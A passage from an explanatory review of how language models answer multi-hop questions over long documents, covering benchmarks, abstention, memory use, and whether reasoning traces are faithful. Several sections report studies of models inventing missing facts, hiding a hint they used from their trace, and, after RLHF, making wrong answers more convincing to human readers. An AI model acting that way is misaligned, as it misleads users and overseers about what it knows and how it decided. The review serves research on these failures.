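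Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. The lowest-scoring of the 18 models got 28.9%, partly because it received no credit for documents that exceeded its maximum input. Three language models graded the answers against a list of required facts and connections, and could give partial credit. On a sample of 60 answers, their grades correlated at about 0.85 with those of human experts.

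The questions fall into seven types. The table shows scores averaged over six leading models, calculated from the paper's results by type and length. The examples apply the types to the Orlin Bridge.

| Type | Example | Up to 128,000 tokens | 128,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions | Which designer was born in Telmark and also built a tunnel? | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| Comparison | Why were the bridge and the tunnel late? | 91.1% | 73.7% |
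| Chain | Where was the designer of the bridge born? | 82.7% | 68.0% |
| Order of events | Did the flood come before the redesign? | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| Hidden explanation | Why did Voss leave the project? | 88.6% | 64.6% |
| Several causes | What combination of faults closed the bridge? | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| What might have happened | Would an inspection have kept it open? | 82.4% | 59.2% |

In the shorter documents, these models did similarly well on all seven types of question. In longer documents, scores for questions with several conditions barely fell, while scores for questions about what might have happened fell by 23 points. When several conditions point to one person, each clue helps to confirm the others. When a question is about an event that never took place, the model has much less to search for.

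Each figure for the shorter documents is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the longer documents are different texts, so length may not be the only cause. The six models averaged about 62% on documents of 512,000 to 724,000 tokens but 71% on even longer ones, so scores didn't fall steadily with length.

Chen and colleagues did not prompt for step-by-step reasoning or compare it with direct answering. WildTrace therefore shows how well models can recover unstated connections, but not whether such reasoning helps.

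### When the passage is missing

In all the tests described so far, the text supports an answer. MuSiQue-Full also pairs answerable questions with unanswerable twins, for which the text doesn't support an answer. The twin of the Orlin question, for example, might lack passage B. Because the questions are paired, a model that always answers or always refuses would fail at least one question in every pair.

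Deleting B but keeping D leaves Sundby, where the tunnel's designer was born, as the only birthplace in the text. A model that looks for any birthplace will answer "Sundby", even though following the chain would show that it stops at Marta Voss.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. The questions came from 20 datasets, including MuSiQue. Some lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false assumption or ask about something nobody knows. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, or giving a partial answer with a clear caveat. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

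Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so the main problem was overconfidence. Recall was close to zero on one set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the description of the patient.

### Reasoning training and the readiness to abstain

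Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were made:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, trained from Qwen2.5 | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and lowered recall by 20 to 28. The 24% average drop in the paper's summary is the mean of the two recall losses, in percentage points. Longer reasoning raised s1.1's accuracy further, but its recall stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

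The traces often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Sometimes the model invented the missing information and continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the models' internal states, which contain information about whether a problem can be solved even when the model answers it anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. With a reward for correct final answers, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while "the information is missing" earns nothing on a problem that has an answer. Training only on such problems therefore never rewards a model for abstaining.

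The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers also tested successive training stages of Tülu 3, another family of models, and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points, much less than the losses in the table. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, about the same as most of the large ordinary models, and giving it more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. The large losses come from two models that learned from other models' traces, so they may be due more to that kind of training than to reasoning in general.

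The researchers ended s1.1's reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer:", which may also have encouraged it to give a definite answer. The averages cover many kinds of question, most of them not multi-hop, so they don't show how often these models would notice that passage B is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often if the prompt described when to do so and told them not to guess, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that strict instructions to abstain worked well with chain-of-thought prompting, though less well for smaller models. Written steps therefore don't always make models overconfident, and their effect depends on how the prompt or training encourages models to handle uncertainty.

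### Refusing too much or too little

More recent results come from Banerjee and colleagues' questions about scientific papers. Some of these questions have no answer in the paper they are about. Three open models were also tested on the questions, with either the full papers or three paragraphs. The last two columns give a score from 0 to 1 on 50 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Refused answerable questions, full papers | Refused answerable questions, 3 paragraphs | Unanswerable, full papers | Unanswerable, 3 paragraphs |
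|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7% | 32.7% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 12.0% | 21.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 |

When given three paragraphs, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B correctly refused more of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused about a third of the answerable ones. They improved because they refused more often in general, not because they were better at detecting missing information. When given full papers, they made fewer unnecessary refusals but answered about half of the unanswerable questions. A long text contains more material that almost answers the question, like passage D.

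Stronger models were not clearly better. When GPT-5 had the full papers, it recognised one of 12 unanswerable questions by one of the study's two measures and four by the other. Twelve questions are too few for a precise estimate, but both results are poor. The experiment did not compare reasoning with direct answering.

### Filling a gap from memory

If the Orlin Bridge were famous, a model might still answer "Telmark" from memory after someone deleted passage B. If the model remembers correctly, that answer is good enough for a user who only wants to know the birthplace, but not for one who is checking what the documents prove, because they no longer support it.

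Tests also differ in whether a model should use its memory. NoLiMa requires memory, since no text in the prompt says that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden. On the unanswerable half of MuSiQue-Full, a remembered answer counts as an error. But when Tao and colleagues deleted the evidence for one hop, current models often still gave the original answer.

The kind of fact also matters. Writers leave out general knowledge, such as the fact that vegans don't eat fish, because they expect readers to have it, but the documents are supposed to supply specific facts such as a particular engineer's birthplace. General knowledge is also less likely to be out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training and found that models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less. Those models had learned more facts, but some of the facts were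 no longer true.

Memory is most clearly a problem when it conflicts with the text, as it can in CRiT-QA. Banerjee and colleagues tested such conflicts by giving their diet questions a second sentence that supplied the missing link, either correctly or in a way that contradicts common knowledge. When the link was false, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most questions as the text required. GLM-5.2 fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%.

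Even when the link was true, some models rarely cited it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the person 65% of the time but the linking sentence only 21% of the time. It may have used the linking sentence without citing it or relied on information from its training, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell which.

A reply can avoid this ambiguity by separating what the passages state from what the model recalls: "The passages name Marta Voss as the designer but do not give her birthplace. From memory, it was Telmark." The user can then see that the birthplace did not come from the documents and still needs checking.

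## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached, or only make it look sound?

A reply that separates what the passages state from what the model remembers is useful only if the separation is accurate. A model can write "Passage B gives Telmark as the birthplace of Marta Voss" even if it would have answered "Telmark" without reading passage B. The sentence is true and the answer follows from it, so the user can't tell from the reply whether the model relied on the passage.

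A reasoning trace can be good in one respect and bad in another. It is factual if the passages support its statements, and consistent if the final answer follows from those statements. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and plausible if human readers find it convincing, whether or not it is right. Researchers often use "faithful" for more than one of these properties, so the percentages they report for faithfulness can measure quite different things.

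### One trace for each failure

These traces all respond to the original Orlin question, whose correct answer is Telmark.

| Failure | Trace | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Not factual | Piet Kran designed the Orlin Bridge. Kran was born in Sundby. So the answer is Sundby. | Passage A names Marta Voss as the designer. |
| Not consistent | Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge. Voss was born in Telmark. So the answer is Sundby. | Both statements are true, but they lead to Telmark. |
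| Not faithful | Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge. Voss was born in Telmark. So the answer is Telmark. | The model remembered "Telmark" from training and would have given it whatever the passages contained. |
| Not plausible | Kran? No, tunnel. Bridge, so Voss. B has Telmark. Telmark. | The steps are sound, but such hasty notes may not convince a reader. |

The trace about Kran may well be faithful, even though it is not factual. If the model did confuse the bridge with the tunnel, the trace shows exactly where it went wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. The Kran trace is also plausible, because it is short and orderly and its second statement is true.

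### Explanations before and after the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether explanations raise accuracy on questions about a text, and whether the explanations themselves are reliable. They used 250 test examples from each of three datasets:

- A synthetic set of two-hop questions, designed to have no shortcuts. The text contains facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle" among similar ones, and the model has to say who hangs out with a student.
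- Adversarial HotpotQA, which gives the model two gold paragraphs and two altered ones of the kind that Jiang and Bansal devised. The researchers balanced questions that one of the models, InstructGPT, had answered correctly with questions it had got wrong.
- E-SNLI, an inference dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Each prompt contained 6 to 32 solved examples, depending on the dataset. The examples had either no explanations, explanations before the answers, or explanations after the answers, and the model followed the same format. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer.

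| Model | Explanation | Synthetic | Adversarial HotpotQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | None | 40.5% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| OPT | Before | 29.6% | 52.6% | 39.3% |
| OPT | After | 40.2% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.5% | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3 | Before | 47.1% | 54.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | After | 51.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| InstructGPT | Before | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
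| InstructGPT | After | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Before | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | After | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

On adversarial HotpotQA, explaining before answering raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points for every model, although scores also varied by several points with the choice of solved examples. On the other two datasets, explaining first lowered accuracy in five of eight cases. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, improved on all three datasets.

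That model also gained 9 points on the synthetic questions when it answered first and explained afterward. Its own explanation came too late to affect its answer, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the solved examples. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model's own trace caused it.

Ye and Durrett then checked the explanations, by hand for adversarial HotpotQA and with a program for the synthetic questions. When InstructGPT explained before answering on adversarial HotpotQA, 91.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 79.6% were factual. One explanation gave the number 64 for a manga series, taken from a distractor, although the passage about that series gives 24. In an inconsistent explanation, the model correctly gave Andrew Johnson's birth year as 1808 and George Atzerodt's as 1835, then concluded that Atzerodt was older.

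The order of answer and explanation made a large difference on the synthetic questions. When InstructGPT answered first, 95.2% of its explanations fitted the answer, but the text supported only 51.6% of them. When it explained first, 64.8% fitted the answer and the text supported 72.8%. An explanation that follows an answer can easily be a justification made to fit it. On adversarial HotpotQA, however, answering first lowered both figures.

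### A false step as a warning

Ye and Durrett also report how often factuality and correctness went together. For adversarial HotpotQA with the explanation first, their percentages imply these counts:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 152 | 47 |
| Non-factual explanation | 3 | 48 |

Of the 51 non-factual explanations, 48 came with a wrong answer. A wrong bridge entity leads to the wrong passage in the next hop, and a mistake in the last hop makes the answer wrong. Non-factual explanations were therefore rare among right answers, at 3 of 155 (2%). When InstructGPT answered before explaining, the figure was 9 of 135 (7%).

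A factual explanation was much weaker evidence that the answer was right. Nearly a quarter of the factual explanations came with wrong answers, and these cases made up half of all the errors. A trace can contain only true statements and still answer a different question. This can happen on REALHOP, where most wrong answers ended on a competing path. Consistency between the explanation and the answer was an even poorer guide, because 76 of InstructGPT's 95 wrong answers followed from their explanations.

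Ye and Durrett used factuality to catch errors automatically. On the synthetic questions, a program checked InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first whose explanation matched two sentences in the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Ordinary prose rarely allows exact matching, so for adversarial HotpotQA they estimated factuality from shared words:

- The score of a sentence is the largest share of its words that appear in any single paragraph.
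- The score of an explanation is the score of its lowest-scoring sentence.

The sentence "Piet Kran designed the Orlin Bridge" shares five of its six words with passage C, so it scores 0.83. "Piet Kran was born in Sundby" scores 1 because all its words appear in passage D. The whole explanation therefore scores 0.83, while the correct explanation scores 1. The difference is small because one wrong word is enough to make a sentence false, and Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal.

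A calibrator, a small model that adjusts confidence scores, then combined this number with the probability that InstructGPT gave its answer. On adversarial HotpotQA, the calibrator ranked the answers without changing them, so that a system could decline to answer when its confidence was low. The researchers measured accuracy at every cut-off, from only the highest-confidence answers to all of them, and averaged the results. This average was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 with explanations written before the answers, and 68.8 with a calibrator trained on 64 labelled questions.

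On E-SNLI, where the calibrator could change the answer, a calibrator trained on 128 labelled examples raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. One that used only the model's probabilities reached 65.4%, so the explanations contributed about three points of the gain.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Correct answers come with faulty explanations much more often when the only possible answers are "true" and "false". In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave models whole books, mostly recent novels, and asked them to explain their reasoning and then judge whether claims about the plot were true. Their dataset, NoCha, pairs each true claim with a false one about the same event. Three of the researchers then checked the explanations for correct verdicts on books they had read themselves.

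| Model | Correct verdicts checked | Explanation wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 13 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 15 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 13 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 27 | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 27 | 65.9% |

Across all five models, 95 of 293 correct verdicts (32%) had a wrong explanation. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that a character called a man named Levi to help her dispose of a body, but supported its verdict with a quotation that included words not in the book.

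Lucky guesses probably explain much of the gap between 32% here and 2% on adversarial HotpotQA. A model that guesses between "true" and "false" is right half the time, and the prompt still requires an explanation. Guessing a person's name or a town is much harder. The samples are small and the models date from 2024, so the differences between individual models are less certain than the general problem.

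In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected traces from ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic questions. Human annotators decided whether the supplied text supported each of 2,044 steps. They found no support for 44% of the steps on MuSiQue and 49% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Of the multi-hop traces with at least one unsupported step, 51.6% still ended in the right answer.

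This last figure is the share of traces with an unsupported step that still end in the right answer. The share of right answers that have an unsupported step also depends on how many other traces are sound and correct. Suppose 100 traces contain an unsupported step and 52 of them end in the right answer. If another 200 traces are sound and correct, 52 of the 252 right answers, or 21%, have an unsupported step. If only 50 other traces are sound and correct, the share is 51%. We can't use the test set to estimate this share for ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed.

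An unsupported step can still be true. The most common error on the multi-hop questions, at 46.2%, was a claim with no basis in the text. This category includes true facts that the model added from memory.

Improving the answers doesn't necessarily improve the steps. When Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters by rewarding only its final answers, its F1 score on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that an automatic judge considered supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. That share fell less for a model with eight billion parameters and barely changed for one with four billion.

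### Checks against a database and a language-model judge

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Nguyen, Luo and colleagues checked reasoning traces against Freebase, a database of 126 million triples. Six models answered questions from memory and wrote their steps in a fixed format. A program found the closest triple for each step, rejected steps without a close match, and tested whether the triples formed an unbroken path from the question to the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call a trace that passes faithful, but their test checks whether the steps are factual and consistent, not whether they produced the answer.

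Answers scored higher than reasoning for every model. The average gap was 15.8 points on the Complex WebQuestions dataset and 16.4 on GrailQA. ChatGPT, for example, scored 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for reasoning on Complex WebQuestions, and 23.7 and 4.2 on GrailQA. These F1 scores also depend on how often a model declined to answer or ignored the format, so the gap can't be read as a share of right answers.

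Some of the gap comes from the checking program missing some sound traces. Two experts reviewed 100 ChatGPT responses on Complex WebQuestions, and the program recognised only 84% of the traces they judged sound. The paper also concludes that the gap widens as models get larger. That is broadly true on GrailQA, but on Complex WebQuestions the gap was slightly smaller for ChatGPT than for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

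In *BRIDGE*, Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) tested newer models on 11,857 questions about scientific papers. The evidence is spread over text, tables and figures, and the models had to give an answer and the evidence for it. A language model scored the answer and the evidence, each from 0 to 5. The table compares direct answering with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Answer score | Evidence score |
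|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.53 → 4.52 | 4.57 → 4.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.37 → 4.41 | 4.29 → 4.40 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.15 → 3.93 | 4.28 → 4.17 |
| Qwen3 | 3.58 → 3.69 | 3.51 → 3.55 |

Writing out steps hardly changed how well the evidence supported the answers, and for Gemini 3 both the answer score and the evidence score fell. There was a larger difference when a search program selected three pages for Gemini instead of letting it use the whole paper. Compared with direct answering on the whole paper, the answer score fell by 1.8 points but the evidence score fell by only 0.7. This is probably because Gemini kept fairly close to the pages it had, but those pages lacked some of the evidence. Xiang and colleagues report only average scores, so we can't tell how many right answers had faulty support.

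### Testing whether the trace produced the answer

Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the trace change with it, because comparing a trace with the passages can't establish whether it is faithful.

One test is to add an irrelevant influence to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues, for example, reordered the options in the solved examples so that the correct one was always "A". Models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Most of the questions were reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, and others were about social stereotypes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted hints into multiple-choice exam questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning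 it in the trace. A similar test of the Orlin question would add the note "A colleague thinks it's Sundby". If the answer changed to Sundby, a faithful trace would mention the colleague.

Another method is to change the trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, mainly on multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and common sense. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered steps probably had little effect on it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) cites all three studies as evidence that a correct answer with a plausible trace does not establish how the model decided. But these tasks did not require combining several supplied passages, and a model may rely on its trace more when it has to combine passages.

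Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested this on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Applied to the Orlin question, their procedure is:

1. The model reads the original passages and writes a trace that ends in "Telmark".
2. The researchers change Telmark to another town, say Arnholt, throughout the gold passages. The model writes a new trace that ends in "Arnholt".
3. The researchers pair each version of the passages with the trace from the other version and have the model give a short answer without further reasoning.

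If the passages now give Telmark and the trace gives Arnholt, the answer shows which of the two the model followed. In one arrangement, the researchers put the trace in the model's own thinking section, after the passages, and the model continued from there. In the other, they put the trace in a new request as ordinary text, followed by the passages. The table shows how often the model followed the passages when they conflicted with the trace.

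| Model | HotpotQA, continued | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continued | MuSiQue, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

In the first arrangement, which is closer to how a reasoning model normally answers, models repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of conflicts, even though the prompt contained the current fact. The trace therefore affected the models' answers. In another test, replacing the correct answer inside a trace with the title of a distractor made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model.

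Most of this influence comes from the end of the trace. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line gave accuracy within two points of keeping the whole trace. The final answer depends on the written conclusion, but the conclusion may not depend on the steps before it. A model could get "Telmark" from memory, write two steps that lead there, and copy "Telmark" from its last line. It would appear to rely on its trace in this test, although the steps did not produce the answer.

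A single test of faithfulness can mislead. Removing the trace lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements, so that test alone would have found no important difference between them. But models followed the current passages 30 to 61 points more often in the new request. For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, most of that difference was due to whether the passages or the trace came last.

*DocTrace* (2026) instead changed the cited evidence. Its system answers questions about long documents and records which parts support each step. Hiding the cited parts changed 264 of 319 correct answers (82.8%), while hiding the same amount of uncited material changed 30 of 313 (9.6%). The citations pointed to text that the answers depended on, but this doesn't show that the system combined the cited facts in the way the steps describe.

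Some researchers want a stricter standard. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful only if its output is consistent and an inserted argument for a different conclusion changes its reasoning or its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard still, with three conditions: changing a relevant step should change the answer, an equal amount of computation without the step's content should not produce the same benefit, and the model's internal state should not have settled on the answer before the trace reaches it. The tests on supplied passages meet the first condition, at least for the conclusion of a trace, but do not address the other two. Irrelevant filler text improved Gemini 3 Pro's answers from memory, so the second condition can't be assumed to hold.

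### How often readers accept a wrong answer

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify. One group saw only the claim. Three others also saw ten retrieved passages, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

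Overall, readers given an explanation were right 74% of the time, about the same as those given passages (73%), and took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But this average doesn't show how readers did on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong. There were only two possible verdicts, so every reader who was wrong about one of these claims chose the same verdict as ChatGPT.

| What readers saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Chose ChatGPT's wrong verdict |
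|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% |
| Passages | 79% | 46% |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% |

When the explanation was wrong, readers did worse than those who had no help. Adding the passages did not clearly solve the problem, though readers with both the explanation and the passages spent slightly longer on each claim than those with only the passages. Each group had just 16 people, so the smaller differences in the last column are uncertain.

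In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects the persuasiveness of wrong answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for replies that people are likely to rate highly. The researchers had a Llama 2 model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward based on ratings of such arguments and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot replies. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, judged the answers.

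| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, so it mainly made wrong answers more convincing. Readers had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. A user who looks up an answer in a long report may also lack the time to read it all.

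Neither study included a group that saw the model's verdict without an explanation, so although people often accepted wrong answers that came with explanations, we can't tell how many of them would have accepted the answers alone. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes could be easier or harder for a reader to catch.

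### Errors that a bare answer hides

Written steps are still useful because they give the reader something to check. If a model wrongly answers "Sundby" but includes the step "Piet Kran designed the Orlin Bridge", the user can find the mistake by comparing that sentence with passage A. Without that step, the user would have to work through the whole question.

In the study by Si and colleagues, when readers who had only an explanation correctly rejected it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7%). For example, ChatGPT called the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. Readers given only the verdict "false" would not have seen the contradiction. Kirichenko and colleagues found that traces can also contain doubts about missing information that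 the final answer leaves out.

Training can remove clues that an answer is wrong without correcting the answer. Before RLHF, the model Wen and colleagues studied sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, the model's wrong answers misled readers far less often.

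Checking a trace works best when the reader compares each step with both the passages and the question. A sentence from a competing path, such as "Ines Dahl restored the Orlin Bridge", matches the text, but the question is about the bridge's designer. A reader who checks only that the quotations are genuine would miss this error.

A trace can be useful for this purpose without being faithful. Passages A and B establish the answer "Telmark" even if the model recalled it from memory. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know how far to trust the model on the next question. If someone corrects passage B to give a different birthplace, a model that relied on the passage will change its answer, but one that relied on memory may still answer "Telmark".

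## Which prompts, checks and training methods make the steps more reliable?

Better prompts, shorter inputs and extra training can prevent some of the mistakes that checking a finished trace could only catch afterwards. Each of these methods suits a particular failure. For example, a model that never finds passage B needs a different fix from one that finds it but misquotes it. Most of the studies below score only the final answers, so their gains are indirect evidence that the steps improved.

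### Searching one hop at a time

The wording of the Orlin question does not lead to passage B, because B mentions only Marta Voss. Self-ask, the prompt that Press and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the model write the question that does lead there. The prompt contains solved examples that break a question into follow-up questions. For the Orlin question, the model then takes these steps:

1. It asks who designed the Orlin Bridge and answers "Marta Voss".
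2. It asks where Marta Voss was born and answers "Telmark".
3. It gives "Telmark" as the final answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting can produce the same facts, but self-ask marks where each sub-question begins and ends. A program can therefore send each sub-question to a search engine and insert the result instead of the model's own answer.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced a related method, IRCoT, which uses the reasoning itself as the search query:

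1. A program searches with the original question and finds passage A, and probably C.
2. The model reads them and writes one sentence, "Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge."
3. The program searches with that sentence. Because it contains her name, the search can now find B.
4. The model writes its next sentence, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer or reaches a limit.

The searches also reduce reasoning errors, since a model without passages is likely to invent a step. However, every sentence requires a search and a model call, and a wrong sentence misdirects the next search. For example, after "Piet Kran designed the Orlin Bridge", the program would search for Kran and find D.

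IRCoT searches after every sentence, but in current search agents the model decides when to search and what to read. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can search, open a result, and cite a document in its answer. The agent had five attempts at each question, and the researchers discarded the questions that it failed every time. In the data they kept, the agent opened more than six documents per question that it did not cite, and 58% of those were near misses that mentioned an entity on the correct chain.

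More searching does not help with every kind of question. Akay and colleagues used Loong, a benchmark where each answer depends on all the documents, to test an agent that could search up to ten times. The agent scored 32.8 out of 100, no better than a single search (33.0), and used three times as many tokens. An agent like this can follow a chain of facts because it can use what it finds at each hop to decide what to look for next. When the facts are unconnected, it can't tell from what it has read that a document is still missing.

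### Answering sub-questions separately

In self-ask, the model sees the whole prompt while it answers each sub-question. If the prompt includes a note saying that a colleague thinks the answer is Sundby, that note can influence every step without appearing in the trace. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). In their method, one call to the model splits the question, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the answers. The call that answers "Where was Marta Voss born?" contains neither the original question nor the note.

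The researchers compared this method, on HotpotQA and several other question sets, with chain-of-thought prompting and with a version in which the model writes and answers all the sub-questions in one continuous reply. Answering the sub-questions separately kept only part of the accuracy gain from chain-of-thought prompting, but it was the most faithful of the three methods when the prompt contained a misleading cue.

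The continuous reply looked less faithful than chain-of-thought prompting in the tests with misleading cues, but more faithful when the researchers altered the trace to see whether the answer changed. They rated it more faithful overall by averaging the measures, but an average is a weak basis for a ranking when the tests disagree.

Separate calls cost more, and they also remove information the model may need. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that was unclear without the original question. For the Orlin question, it might write "Where was she born?", and a call that contains only those words doesn't identify "she".

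### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues found that input length alone can impair a model's reasoning, and proposed a remedy that uses two calls. In the first, the model reads the long text and recites everything relevant to the question. The second call contains only the question and the recited evidence, so the model reasons over a shorter text.

They tested this with GPT-4o on two tasks from RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests. The second task uses HotpotQA questions, and its results were:

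| Length in tokens | Answering from the full text | Reciting first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 71.2% | 73.2% | +2.0 |
| 8,000 | 71.4% | 74.0% | +2.6 |
| 16,000 | 69.4% | 72.8% | +3.4 |
| 32,000 | 68.4% | 72.4% | +4.0 |
| 64,000 | 67.0% | 70.6% | +3.6 |
| 128,000 | 63.2% | 65.4% | +2.2 |

The gain grew with text length up to 32,000 tokens and then shrank, perhaps because the model recited less accurately from the longest texts. On the other task, which needs only one passage, the gain was between 0 and 2.6 points.

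Mistral 7B, a weaker model, gained far more on an easier search. When 26,250 tokens of essays separated the facts from the question, reciting the facts before answering raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, so a shorter input does not explain the whole improvement.

If the recitation leaves out passage B, the second call cannot recover it. The method can reduce synthesis failures, but it makes recognition failures permanent. Du and colleagues recommend it only for models that already find the evidence accurately. They left out RULER results for the open models because missed evidence made those models score lower with the method than with ordinary answering.

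### One sub-agent per document

Akay and colleagues try to prevent recognition failures by making sure that a model searches every document. Their system, SPD-RAG, works in three stages:

1. A coordinator reads the question, but not the documents, and writes a list of facts to look for.
2. Each document gets its own sub-agent, which searches only that document. It must try at least two searches before it reports a fact as missing, and it can make at most five.
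3. Another model call merges all the reports into one answer.

The researchers tested it on 102 Loong questions, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text. They compared it with a model that received all the documents at once and with the two search methods described above. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Task | Questions | All documents at once | One search | Repeated search | One sub-agent per document |
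|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 27 | 86.6 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Comparison | 15 | 42.7 | 37.7 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| Grouping | 49 | 67.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 57.2 |
| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 60.9 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 44.1 |
| All | 102 | 68.0 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 58.1 |

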